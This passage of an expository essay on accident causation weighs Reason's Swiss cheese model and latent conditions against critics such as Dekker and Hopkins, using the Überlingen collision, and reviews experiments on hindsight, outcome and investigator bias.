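| 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 | 19 times as high |
| 85% | 1.1 | 0.33 | 3.4 times as high |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 | The same |
| 99% | 0.96 | 5.0 | One fifth as high |

A collection of accident reports would look the same in all five cases. Someone who read only the reports could not tell a very dangerous flaw from a harmless one, or even from one more common in safe organisations. Reading a thousand reports would establish the 95% more precisely but leave the other share unknown.

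Adding a group of accident-free organisations solves the problem only if people examine both groups equally closely. Suppose a flaw exists in 90% of organisations in both groups and is unrelated to accidents. Accident investigators, who may spend two years on a case, always find it, while routine auditors find it half the time. The flaw will then be on record in 90% of organisations with accidents and 45% of those without. If 1 in 1,000 organisations has an accident, those with the flaw on record will seem about 11 times as likely to have one as the rest. Hindsight bias could widen the gap further, because the investigators know the outcome. The safest way to avoid both errors is to examine all the organisations in the same way before anyone knows which will have an accident.

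People can learn about some dangers without such a comparison. An engineer can measure the grip of a worn tyre on a snowy test track, and the BFU could calculate how much time the missing visual warning would have given the Zurich controller. Such evidence can show that a flaw weakens a defence, but not how often the other defences make up for the weakness, so it leaves open how much the flaw raises the risk of an accident.

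### What is left of general prediction

These arguments are close to decisive against specific prediction, which Reason had never promised, but they are weaker against general prediction. In the critics' own example of poor training, the 14,990 organisations without the flaw have 5 accidents, or about 1 in 3,000. Organisations with the flaw are more than three times as likely to have an accident. The increase from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000 looks trivial because it compares organisations that have the flaw with an average made up mostly of the same organisations.

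The checklist looks even better by this measure, because the organisations it flags are about 80 times as likely to have an accident as the ones it clears. A regulator who could inspect only a tenth of the organisations could use it to reach 90 of the 100 that would go on to have an accident. The checklist would still be very useful to a regulator, even though over 99% of its alarms would be false. No calculation can show whether a real checklist performs nearly this well.

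The objection that every organisation has latent conditions is also compatible with some organisations having more than others. To use Reason's comparison, everyone has a blood pressure, but doctors still learn something from how high it is. Cook also seems to rely on differences of degree. He complained that remedies adopted after accidents usually make systems more complex and so increase the potential number of latent failures. This is worrying only if systems with more latent failures tend to be more dangerous, which was Reason's first assumption.

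A mathematical model helps show how both sides could be right. In *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure*, Robert Frosch pointed out that the Swiss cheese model is a percolation model, although Reason did not call it that. Physicists use such models to study how connected paths form through a material. Frosch imagined a branching tree of links, each failing with probability *p*. A string of connected failures is an accident, and a string that reaches the centre of the tree is a catastrophe. In an endless tree with *z* links at every junction, an endless string of failures is possible only when *p* exceeds 1/(*z* − 1).

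With three links at each junction, this threshold is one half. Let *Q* be the chance that a given branch has no endless string of failures. This happens if the branch's first link holds, or if that link fails but neither of the two branches beyond it has one. So *Q* = (1 − *p*) + *pQ*², and above the threshold the relevant solution is *Q* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. Three branches meet at the centre, so the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an endless string of failures along at least one of them, is 1 − *Q*³. This is zero when *p* is 50% or less, but 11% when *p* is 51%, 45% when it is 55% and 70% when it is 60%.

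In this model, nobody can tell whether a particular failed link will become part of a catastrophe. Frosch concluded that "any occurrence may be an accident precursor", which is almost the same as the critics' complaint. But the proportion of failed links determines the chance of a catastrophe, and he expected researchers to be able to predict the general statistical properties of accidents. The model also suggests that extra flaws may matter little in a sound system but a great deal in one near its threshold. If so, two organisations with similar scores could face very different risks.

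Frosch described this as a "toy model" that still needed testing against real data. Real organisations are not endless trees, and their failures are often connected, as they were at Überlingen. Nobody knows how to measure *p* for a company. The model shows that general prediction can work where specific prediction is hopeless, but it is not evidence that it does so in airlines or hospitals.

Some evidence from aviation suggests that researchers can identify weaknesses by studying ordinary work. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook recall that in 1947 investigators were attributing military air crashes to pilot error. Fitts and Jones studied how pilots used their cockpits. They found that pilots fairly often misread an instrument or operated the wrong control, especially when busy, and linked these errors to the design of the displays and controls. Most of the errors did no harm,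 because the pilot noticed in time or nothing else went wrong. Although crashes had prompted the question, the researchers could see the weakness in flights that ended safely.

Woods and Cook concluded from research of this kind that people are often good at predicting what kind of errors will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many. Knowing the kind of error helps a designer, who can separate two controls that pilots confuse. But Reason also needed predictions about numbers, because under his theory some organisations will have more accidents than others.

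The critics may also be more right about some kinds of weakness than others. In a letter printed with Frosch's, Ron Westrum, whose classification of organisations Reason had borrowed, sorted accidents by whether their dominant feature was violations, neglect, overload or design flaws. He thought that an outside analyst could see clear signs of the first three. Design flaws arise when a deliberate decision has consequences that nobody suspects, and they can exist in an organisation with no symptoms of trouble. Westrum called these observations impressionistic, but they suggest a limit to questionnaires such as Tripod Delta, which infer hidden weaknesses from everyday symptoms. He believed that when the best-run organisations have accidents, design flaws are most often the reason, so the questionnaires may be least informative in those organisations. At Zurich, an outsider could have seen from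 the roster that the single-controller nights risked overload, but not that the rules about TCAS were dangerous.

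## The case that prevention does not depend on prediction

Some of Reason's defenders accept that nobody can foresee an accident from its latent conditions, but argue that prevention doesn't require this. They say safety specialists need only find out what would have stopped past accidents and put it in place. If they are right, the critics' objection about prediction does not undermine safety work.

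### Sufficient causes and but-for causes

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), an essay for a volume in Reason's honour, the sociologist Hopkins argued that prevention does not depend on prediction. He was replying in part to Leveson, who had called the Swiss cheese model a reinvention of H. W. Heinrich's picture of accidents from the 1930s. Heinrich compared an accident to a row of dominoes in which the first to fall brings down all the others.

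In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is what Hopkins calls a sufficient cause, meaning that it inevitably produces the outcome as long as nothing else relevant changes. Anyone who sees it fall can predict that the last domino will fall too. Hardly any workplace is this simple. People can't be sure they know every relevant factor, and the factors may change before anything goes wrong. Hopkins therefore agrees with the critics that nobody can confidently predict the future of a complex system from its flaws.

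Hopkins denies that investigators are trying to predict accidents, and writes that "accident prevention does not require that we predict the future". They look for but-for causes, without which the accident would not have happened but which need not make it inevitable. The missing visual warning at Überlingen was one. With the warning on the screen, the controller would have had ample time to separate the aircraft. Without it, the collision could still have been avoided in several ways, for example if the Tupolev crew had obeyed TCAS. An investigator who knows this can recommend that controllers always have the warning, and can expect similar collisions to become less likely.

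Hopkins also thinks that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, and seldom because of a freak coincidence. Suppose a plant has four independent barriers and each fails on 1 occasion in 100. All four will fail together on 1 occasion in 100 million. If two are missing, the other two will fail together on 1 occasion in 10,000, which is 10,000 times as often. An inspector can find the missing barriers by comparing the plant with its design, and restoring them helps against many triggers, including some that nobody has thought of. This is a good argument for checking barriers, but it relies on an earlier forecast, because the plant's designers had to decide which dangers were serious enough to need a barrier.

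### Dekker's objections to looking back

Hopkins aimed the same argument at Dekker. He quotes a passage from *Safety Differently* (2015) in which Dekker claims that the best social analysts question the value of studying accidents in retrospect, because the past cannot entirely determine the future. Hopkins successfully rebuts this passage by arguing that if the past does not entirely determine the future, investigators can't find sufficient causes but can still find but-for causes.

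Dekker's other writings contain objections that this argument does not answer. After a runway collision at Linate airport in Milan, Dekker (2004) wrote in *Just Culture* that every organisation has scarce resources and poor communication, and that it is impossible to connect such problems beforehand with even "the potential of an accident". That would rule out general predictions as well as specific ones. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) is less sweeping, and accepts that decision-makers can assess how probable outcomes are, though they cannot be certain of them.

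They still had two doubts about retrospective analysis. One was that organisations keep changing, partly in response to accidents, so investigators never examine quite the same system that failed. The other was that somebody has to pick out the important events from everything that happened, and the choice depends on the analyst's background, beliefs and purposes. They called this selection "an act of construction" and wanted investigators to gather several differing accounts instead of one official story. Dekker's earlier article, *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, had gone as far as advising people to "stop looking for causes", because the same ordinary work produces both success and failure.

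The advice to stop looking seems too strong. The BFU's calculation of how much time the visual warning would have given the controller is right or wrong regardless of what the investigators believed or wanted. But it gave them no basis for choosing to study the warning over the roster, the telephones or the rules about TCAS, and Hopkins's distinction between kinds of cause does not remove that choice.

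### Whether hindsight helps or misleads

Hopkins distinguishes between two uses of hindsight. In a negligence case, hindsight is a source of bias, because people who know the outcome may too readily conclude that a reasonable person would have acted differently. But Hopkins calls hindsight "a virtue, not a vice" for an investigator who wants to prevent the next accident, because the aim is to see what the people involved could not see. He adds that Turner's doctoral thesis was about turning hindsight into foresight.

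Dekker agrees with him about blame. Dekker and colleagues cite the space shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003 after debris from its external fuel tank struck it during launch. NASA had gradually come to treat such strikes as a maintenance issue instead of a danger to the flight. Dekker and colleagues think it unfair to single out this decision for punishment afterwards, because it was one among tens of thousands like it. But they also think knowing the outcome makes a decision look as if it led inevitably to the accident, and this could mislead even someone who is only looking for lessons.

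Hopkins is right about some findings, such as whether a warning would have left the controller enough time. Investigators can calculate that from times and distances, and knowing about the collision doesn't bias the answer. Hindsight is more dangerous when they judge how serious a weakness was, because that depends on what it would have done on all the other nights. Even if it blames nobody, a company that overrates the cause of its last accident may spend money fixing it that would have saved more lives elsewhere.

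### Usefulness as a defence

Larouzee and Le Coze also defend the Swiss cheese model on practical grounds. They value it as a picture that people from different professions, including regulators, can share, and credit it with shifting attention from individuals to the wider system. They answer critics who find it too vague by quoting the poet Paul Valéry's remark that what is simple is always wrong and what is not simple is unusable.

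Reason held much the same view. In a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, he said that the model was irrefutable but not meant for that kind of test. His co-authors included Hollnagel, a critic of his. Two years later, Reason wrote that the truth about accidents is "mostly unknowable" and matters less than "practical utility", in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote.

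If the model is judged by its usefulness rather than its predictions, someone should be able to show that organisations using it choose better repairs or have fewer accidents. Its popularity does not show either. Perneger's survey of health professionals is not encouraging, since only half of them understood the arrow through the holes as a path towards an accident, and few thought of adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer.

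This defence also means giving up something Reason wanted. Larouzee and Le Coze themselves describe the main contribution of his pathogen metaphor as the suggestion that people must detect latent conditions and deal with them before an accident. If Hopkins is right, investigators can use the Swiss cheese picture without being able to do this, but that is not a defence of the theory Reason put forward in 1990.

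### Choosing which flaw to repair

Hopkins grants that every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes. For example, an injured worker would not have been hurt if she had stayed at home that day, but knowing this does not help prevent accidents. He therefore recommends concentrating on causes "within the capacity of someone to control".

His rule works well for discarding causes. Dekker and colleagues describe an accident at Taipei in which an airliner's crew tried to take off from a closed runway. A taxiway light had burnt out, and the airport's lighting and signs were deficient. They trace these problems to Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations, which meant that international design rules did not formally apply to its airports, and they trace that exclusion to the conflict between Mao's communists and Chiang Kai-shek's nationalists. An airport manager can replace a burnt-out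 light but has no control over these political causes.

But the rule leaves far too many causes on the list. Hudson (2014), one of the Tripod team, said in a lecture that an industrial accident easily has more than 100 causes, and that investigators' funding limits how many they identify. Before an accident, the list may be much longer. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force for the space shuttle at any time, each allowing flights to continue despite an unresolved potential problem. NASA could have worked on any of these problems, but not on all of them at once. It also wasn't always clear what NASA could control. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external tank, and all their attempts to stop it had failed.

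Überlingen is a harder case. According to the BFU's account, TCAS was a but-for cause of the collision, because the controller's late instruction would have worked without it. TCAS was also within the control of the regulators who had made it compulsory. Hopkins's two criteria would therefore allow an investigator to recommend removing it from airliners. No sensible investigator would do so, because TCAS can be expected to prevent many more collisions than it causes. That expectation is a general prediction, and the evidence for it has to come from other flights.

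Hopkins could reply that he meant barriers that had failed, whereas TCAS worked as its designers intended. But someone who looks only for failed barriers will tend to recommend more barriers, and these can be dangerous too. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Anyone who recommends a new safeguard is predicting that it will prevent more harm than it causes.

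Such predictions can be rough. Suppose an airline can afford only one of two equally priced repairs, and investigators have shown that its last crash would not have happened without both flaws. The airline estimates that one flaw, if left alone, would contribute to another crash about once in 50 years, and the other about once in 5,000. Even if it has overestimated the first risk fivefold and underestimated the second fivefold, the true figures are once in 250 years and once in 1,000, so repairing the first flaw is still the better choice. Errors of that size could easily reverse the order if the two risks were close together. The airline hardly needs a forecast for a repair that costs almost nothing and has no side effects, such as correcting a misprint in a manual, but it needs a better forecast as repairs become more expensive or disruptive.

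Hopkins describes statistical causes in a footnote. Smoking is a statistical cause of lung cancer because the two are correlated even after researchers allow for other explanations, and because a plausible theory explains the correlation. This is true whether or not a particular smoker gets lung cancer.

| Kind of cause | What it means | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The accident must follow if nothing else changes | Make a specific prediction |
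| But-for | The accident would not have happened without it | Say what would have stopped that accident |
| Statistical | Accidents are more common where it is present, for reasons other than coincidence | Make a general prediction |

The claim that a repair will make future accidents less likely is statistical, and identifying a but-for cause is not enough to establish it. Hopkins had nearly conceded this in 2014, when he pointed out in *Issues in safety science* that causal analysis "does not lead directly to recommendations for prevention". Investigators of major accidents aim to make such recommendations, but strictly speaking they need further argument or evidence from beyond the accident to support them. Hopkins's case against the critics therefore holds for specific prediction, but prevention still depends on general prediction.

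Some researchers look for the extra evidence by pooling accidents. In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues compared the findings of investigations into twelve disasters in hazardous industries and found significant similarities in their organisational and cultural precursors. Twelve cases provide more evidence than one, but all of them ended in disaster, so the study still lacks a comparison with accident-free organisations.

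### Noticing trouble and recovering from it

Another way to avoid choosing among thousands of flaws is to take precautions that work against many kinds of accident. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a shipowner can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink. The shipowner does have to predict that some ships will sink slowly enough for people to get off, but that general prediction is easy to make.

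The resilience engineering school applies similar reasoning to whole organisations. Its founding book, *Resilience Engineering* (2006), edited by Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson, treats failure as a result of the adjustments people must make to cope with a complicated world. These adjustments are always approximate because time and resources are limited. Woods and Hollnagel complained in the opening chapter, *Prologue*, that hindsight has often dominated safety research and practice. In later slides, Hollnagel (2010) argued that many accidents come from unexpected combinations of ordinary variations in people's work, and that managers can't base safety on hindsight, tables of errors or calculated probabilities of failure.

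Aircraft maintenance shows why listing flaws may be the wrong way to prevent accidents. Dekker cites research by McDonald and colleagues, who found that mechanics could not do a third of maintenance jobs by following the formal procedures. Almost all the mechanics used unofficial documents. An inspector could record each departure from the rules as a flaw, but many of these departures keep the aircraft flying. On the resilience view, managers would do better to make sure people notice when an adjustment is going wrong and have the time, staff and equipment to recover.

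At Überlingen, part of this system worked. The controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger but could not reach Zurich by telephone. A reliable emergency line might have saved both aircraft. People could have seen the value of such a line without foreseeing that night's events, because it would have been just as useful if something other than a late Airbus had distracted the Zurich controller.

But the resilience view also relies on prediction. It depends on the assumption that trouble usually gives some sign while there is still time to act, and that people can tell the sign from the ordinary disorder of work. Dekker gives reasons to doubt this. He thinks that organisations look equally messy inside however close they are to an accident, and he called it "incredibly difficult, if not impossible" to recognise a gradual drift towards failure, even from outside. If he is right, managers should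 spend more on recovery than on early warning. They would still have to predict which kinds of emergency their spare staff and equipment will need to handle, since nobody can afford enough for all of them.

The view also implies that more resilient organisations will have fewer or less serious accidents than others facing the same hazards. To check this, researchers need a way to recognise resilience that doesn't depend on an organisation's accident record. Hollnagel's web page on *Resilience Engineering* lists assessing and measuring resilient performance among the field's aims. An older school studied "high reliability organisations", which supposedly run dangerous operations with very few accidents. One researcher defined these organisations by their record, as ones that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues objected that almost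 any organisation still in business would qualify, and that researchers should instead compare accident rates for a particular activity over the same period.

Hopkins found it hard to see where resilience engineering goes beyond that older theory. Leveson, although she co-edited the 2006 book, also rejected the contrast Hollnagel later drew between conventional safety work and his own approach. In *Safety III* (2020), she wrote that after 40 years in safety engineering she did not recognise his description of conventional practice. These criticisms concern how new the approach is rather than whether it prevents accidents, which is harder to establish. Stoop and Dekker (2012), in *Are safety investigations pro-active?*, noted that even modern safety management systems, which are meant to look ahead, are hard to judge by their measured performance. A lack of spare staff or working telephones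 is itself a latent condition, so researchers would have to test the resilience view much as Reason proposed to test his own theory.

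## How knowing the outcome changes what people judge and what investigators find

Hopkins sees hindsight as an advantage for an investigator, while Dekker and colleagues suspect that it makes accidents look more inevitable than they were. Psychologists have studied how hindsight affects judgment by giving several groups of people the same facts and telling only some groups the outcome. Accident investigators always know the outcome, so these experiments help to show how far to trust their judgment of which weaknesses were obvious or dangerous beforehand.

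### Fischhoff's experiments

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more likely or more foreseeable than it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the first direct tests in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

Students in Israel read a description of about 150 words of an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. According to the passage, the Gurkas were few but brave, the British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. Each event had four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace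 settlement, and a stalemate without one.

One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that said how events had turned out. Each of the four was told a different outcome, so three were told something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage, and rated how relevant each fact in it was.

In one version of the experiment, students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57%. This was the largest difference Fischhoff found, but the reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons he could make, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, but only about 2% of the students who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

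Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed relevant to students, and this effect bears more directly on latent conditions. Students who did not know the ending rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator who reads a company's records after an accident is in a similar position, because the accident affects which entries look like warnings. It doesn't change how every entry looks, though. The governor-general's decision to deal with the Gurkas "once and for all" seemed relevant to students whatever ending they had read.

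Fischhoff then tested whether people could ignore the outcome. He had 80 other students read an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who did not know it, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students had answered. Those who had read an outcome overestimated by 8.7 points how likely it had seemed to people who hadn't. They also gave more reasons for their answers than students who had not read an outcome, perhaps because it is easier to find reasons for something after learning that it happened.

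These two experiments help to rule out the explanation that people were legitimately learning from the outcome. Someone who has seen the Gurkas win two of four similar wars, and then learns that they won a fifth, has good grounds for raising the estimate for the next war from 50% to 60%. But the students in the later experiments had to say how things would have looked without knowing the outcome, and most could not.

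The result has held up well. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject and reports that the bias affects young and old people around the world. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) cites two reviews that combined many experiments and found average effects of 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't. The bias is therefore moderate, and many individuals show little sign of it.

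The effect of knowing the outcome is harder to estimate for accidents. Even the least likely outcome in Fischhoff's first experiment seemed to have a 6% chance beforehand, and a collision like the one at Überlingen is far rarer. If knowing about an accident only doubled its perceived odds, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, it still wouldn't seem foreseeable. But Fischhoff found that reporting an outcome multiplied its perceived odds more when it had seemed less likely. This suggests a larger effect for accidents, though his figures don't show how much larger.

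### Which part of hindsight bias matters

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three parts. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have seen it coming ("I knew it would happen"). Experiments suggest that the three parts can vary separately, though Roese and Vohs call the evidence sparse.

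Knowing the outcome can also distort witnesses' memories of what they expected. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their estimates. When they thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. After an accident, an employee may likewise sincerely but wrongly remember having expected it.

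Foreseeability matters most for blame, because people decide whether managers should have noticed a weakness partly by asking how easy it was to see. Inevitability matters more for the dispute about prediction, because someone who thinks that leaving one controller on duty at night in Zurich was almost bound to end in a collision will overestimate how strongly the same practice indicates danger at other centres.

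A weakness can be real even if knowing the outcome changes how people judge it. The British officers had learned caution the hard way whichever ending a student read. Zurich controllers had worked alone at night for years, which would be just as true if the two aircraft had missed each other. The experiments undermine people's confidence about how visible or dangerous a weakness was. A critic who uses hindsight bias to argue that investigators invent latent conditions goes beyond what Fischhoff found.

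A weakness is a partial exception when the only evidence for it is someone's memory. In a 1999 experiment by Carli, which Roese and Vohs describe, people read about a romantic encounter. A week later, those whose version ended in rape misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending. An employee's account of how colleagues used to behave can change in the same way, unlike a roster or a radar recording.

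According to Roese and Vohs, people show more hindsight bias when an event has a simple causal explanation. Surprising events can also produce a strong bias, but only if people manage to explain them. A good accident report may therefore increase its readers' bias, since its purpose is to explain a confusing event. Roese and Vohs also describe Robyn Dawes's argument that people thinking about the future recognise that many causes can lead to many outcomes, but when they look back they concentrate on the one outcome that occurred. They then overlook the role of chance and overestimate how much they could have predicted.

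Roese and Vohs accept some uses of hindsight. A doctor who finds a tumour on a new X-ray should use that knowledge to treat the patient, but should not assume that another doctor could have seen it on an earlier X-ray that looks normal. Hopkins's defence of hindsight is similar and has the same difficulty, because people choosing what to repair next have to judge how dangerous a weakness was in the past.

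### Judging precautions and decisions by their results

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by the psychologists Baron and Hershey for this concept. Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias because someone can accept that a bad result was unlikely and still think worse of the decision that led to it.

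The experiment closest to the question of latent conditions is Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), which, as Strohmaier and colleagues describe it, asked prospective jurors about measures to prevent flood damage. People who did not know whether a flood had occurred considered the measures largely appropriate, while those who knew that one had occurred considered the same measures insufficient. In Reason's terms, the second group judged that a defence was missing.

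A fairly small bias can have this effect if the decision was close. Suppose a town should build a flood barrier when the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%, and a careful person would put the chance at 7%, so leaving the barrier out is reasonable. If news of a flood doubles the odds, as an outcome report did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, the same person will put the earlier chance at about 13%, conclude that the town was negligent, and count the missing barrier as a management failure.

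The severity of an outcome can also influence professional judges. Strohmaier's *Making sense of business failure* (2020) describes an experiment in which judges considered a mayor who had ordered a new road. Some read that the building work would disturb local animals temporarily, and others that the animals would die. The second group believed more strongly that the mayor had harmed the environment intentionally, though the severity of the harm is poor evidence of what the mayor intended.

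Strohmaier and colleagues mention two more encouraging studies. In one, judges managed to ignore what a police search had found when deciding whether the police had sufficient grounds to search. In the other, judges showed less hindsight bias than mock jurors. But one of the reviews they cite found no difference between experts and other people. As further support, they cite a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney on how outcomes affect doctors' judgements of care.

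Earlier studies of legal professionals were few and often small, so Strohmaier and colleagues ran two large experiments with bankruptcy specialists, most of whom investigate or decide on directors' liability in their work. In the first, they analysed the answers of 633 members of a European professional body, who all read about a struggling company whose new chief executive proposed a risky rescue plan. Half also read that the company had gone bankrupt.

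The specialists who knew about the bankruptcy judged that it had been 52% likely, compared with 48% among the others, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the outcome. Their opinions of the plan differed much more. On an 11-point scale where higher meant worse, those who knew the outcome rated the plan 6.2 on average, compared with 4.8 among the others. That difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while the difference in judged likelihood is about a fifth of one.

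The second experiment had 836 participants from a worldwide body and added a version in which the plan saved the company.

| Average judgement | Ending unknown | Company went bankrupt | Company survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad the plan was (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Earlier likelihood of bankruptcy | 34% | 42% | – |
| Earlier likelihood of rescue | 24% | – | 31% |
| Director's legal responsibility for a bankruptcy (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.3 | – |

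People's opinion of the plan rose more when they knew it had succeeded than it fell when they knew it had failed. Assessors who try to learn from accident-free organisations may therefore overlook weaknesses that they would criticise after an accident, because they know about the good safety record.

The last row of the table is an exception. Knowing about the bankruptcy raised ratings of the director's legal responsibility in the first experiment, but not in the second. This may be because everyone in the second experiment read the bankruptcy ending before answering that question, though some read it only as a hypothetical. Imagining a disaster in detail may affect judgements of responsibility about as much as knowing that it happened.

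People who believed strongly in free will showed more bias in judging a bankruptcy. In the second experiment, knowing about the bankruptcy raised their estimate of its likelihood by 12 points, compared with fewer than 4 among those with weak beliefs. Belief in free will made no such difference when the company survived. Strohmaier and colleagues treated the belief as a rough indicator of how inclined people are to punish, and concluded that a wish to blame someone probably accounts for part of the bias, though they did not measure that wish directly. If they are right, safety investigators whose task excludes blame may judge the past somewhat more fairly than lawyers do, but the experiments included no such investigators.

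### What you look for is what you find

Hindsight affects how people weigh facts. Accident investigators also decide which facts to collect, and their expectations can influence the result. Safety researchers sum this up as "what you look for is what you find". An investigator with a list of operator errors will ask what the operators did wrong, while one who uses Tripod's eleven types will ask about training and procedures. Neither can use the resulting tally to show that most accidents come from operators, or from management, because the method helped to determine the answer.

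Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005), in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, point out that the causes an analyst identifies determine how a company responds, whatever the actual causes were. They thought earlier studies of bias were too unlike real investigations, in which people must choose what information to gather, so they developed simulated ones.

MacLean's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (University of Victoria, 2010), used a simulation to test the effect of prior knowledge. MacLean first surveyed 169 Canadian investigators. Most worked for the organisations whose accidents they investigated, and 70% of those who answered the question usually knew the people involved. They generally considered this an advantage. When asked who should investigate an accident, 86% chose someone with at least some knowledge of the people, equipment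 or job. But in 39 of their 64 comments on how prior knowledge affected their final decisions, they described it as a hindrance.

In the first experiment, 153 students investigated an accident in which a truck tyre exploded while a worker was inflating it, injuring a bystander. Beforehand, in what was presented as a warm-up exercise, they had read a safety report on the worker and another on the tyre. Some students read that the worker had a poor safety record and the tyre a neutral one, and the others read the reverse. Each student had also written an explanation of a different, fictitious accident that blamed whichever had the poor record.

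All the students then read the same account of the explosion. Those who had read about an unsafe worker attributed 61% of the cause to the worker and 27% to the tyre. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre attributed 55% to the tyre and 36% to the worker. A poor record might justify looking more closely at someone, but it was not evidence about what happened that day.

MacLean next gave everyone two new pieces of evidence, one pointing mainly to the worker and the other mainly to the tyre. On average, the students thought both slightly supported their original explanation. Their confidence rose from 67 to 79 on a 100-point scale.

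Contrary to what MacLean expected, the safety reports did not affect which kinds of information the students asked for. The students' expectations changed what they concluded from the evidence, but apparently not what they looked for. This test was crude, because the students could only divide their requests between the worker, the tyre and everything else. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people find what they expect, but it is weaker evidence that they search only where they expect to find it.

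MacLean repeated the experiment with 39 professional investigators. They wanted more information than the students and considered more causes besides the worker and the tyre. The safety reports influenced their first judgements, but by the final judgement the effect was no longer statistically significant. By then the professionals attributed an average of 51% of the cause to the worker and 28% to the tyre, whichever report they had read. MacLean interpreted this as a general readiness to blame human error. With only 6 to 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of moderate size.

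Later work supports MacLean's interpretation. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, combined the results of several studies and found that professionals had a stronger bias towards human error than students. The professionals were also wrongly confident that they were objective. The averages in MacLean's thesis fit this finding. The professionals attributed less of the cause to the worker than the students did, but they attributed 15 points more to the worker than to the tyre, compared with a difference of about 10 points among the students.

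This bias matters for Reason's theory because it makes latent conditions harder to find. Investigators who are too ready to blame a worker may stop before they find an organisational weakness. If they do find one, hindsight may lead them to exaggerate its importance. Critics of Reason tend to worry about the exaggeration, but stopping too early could partly explain why Uchida's review of Japanese ships' engine accidents attributed so few to organisational failures.

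MacLean's experiments can't show how the two mistakes balance out, because they excluded latent conditions. In a pilot study, professionals had attributed part of the cause to underlying matters such as supervision, management and training. MacLean then rewrote the instructions so participants would consider only direct causes. The pilot had eight participants, but it suggests that some investigators look beyond the worker and the equipment without prompting.

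Finding more weaknesses does not always help. The Chemical Engineer's *The Imperfections of Accident Analysis* describes a hazardous site where every investigation produced new recommendations. Eventually the new initiatives threatened to interfere with the site's existing good practices.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy, telling people to ignore the outcome, did not eliminate the bias in either Fischhoff's students or the bankruptcy specialists. People can't easily correct for knowing the outcome when they don't notice that it has changed their view.

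Asking people to explain how things could have happened differently has better support. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias decreases when people consider other causal explanations for the outcome. MacLean describes three experiments by Hirt and Markman (1995) on a related bias, the tendency to think something more likely after explaining how it might happen. Considering any plausible alternative reduced this bias, and more plausible alternatives reduced it further. An investigator could apply the method to Überlingen by explaining how the same night might have ended safely, for example if the Tupolev crew had obeyed TCAS.

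MacLean also tested a short lesson on "tunnel vision", the habit of seeking evidence for one explanation and ignoring the rest. The lesson defined the problem, gave examples from industrial investigations and encouraged students to consider alternatives. Students who took it asked for more information and were less confident in their conclusions. Among those who had read about an unsafe worker, the lesson also removed the difference between how much of the cause they finally attributed to the worker and how much to the tyre.

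After the lesson, students who had read about an unsafe tyre overcorrected, attributing significantly more of the cause to the worker than to the tyre. MacLean argues that they corrected for the bias they had noticed against the tyre, but not for their general tendency to blame people. The lesson had made them aware of tunnel vision but had not led them to think of more possible causes.

The lesson seemed to work better for professionals. Among those who took it, the report they had read made no significant difference to how much of the cause they attributed to the worker and the tyre. They also attributed 33% of the cause to other factors, compared with 19% among professionals who had not taken the lesson. But only 16 professionals took it, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the bias had disappeared.

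More elaborate methods have had less testing. In one, investigators imagine that a crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be wrong, then work out what else could have happened. In another, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, intelligence analysts draw up a table showing how each piece of evidence supports or contradicts each explanation. The US National Research Council noted in 2010 that nobody had yet validated this method, although analysts had used it for more than 30 years.

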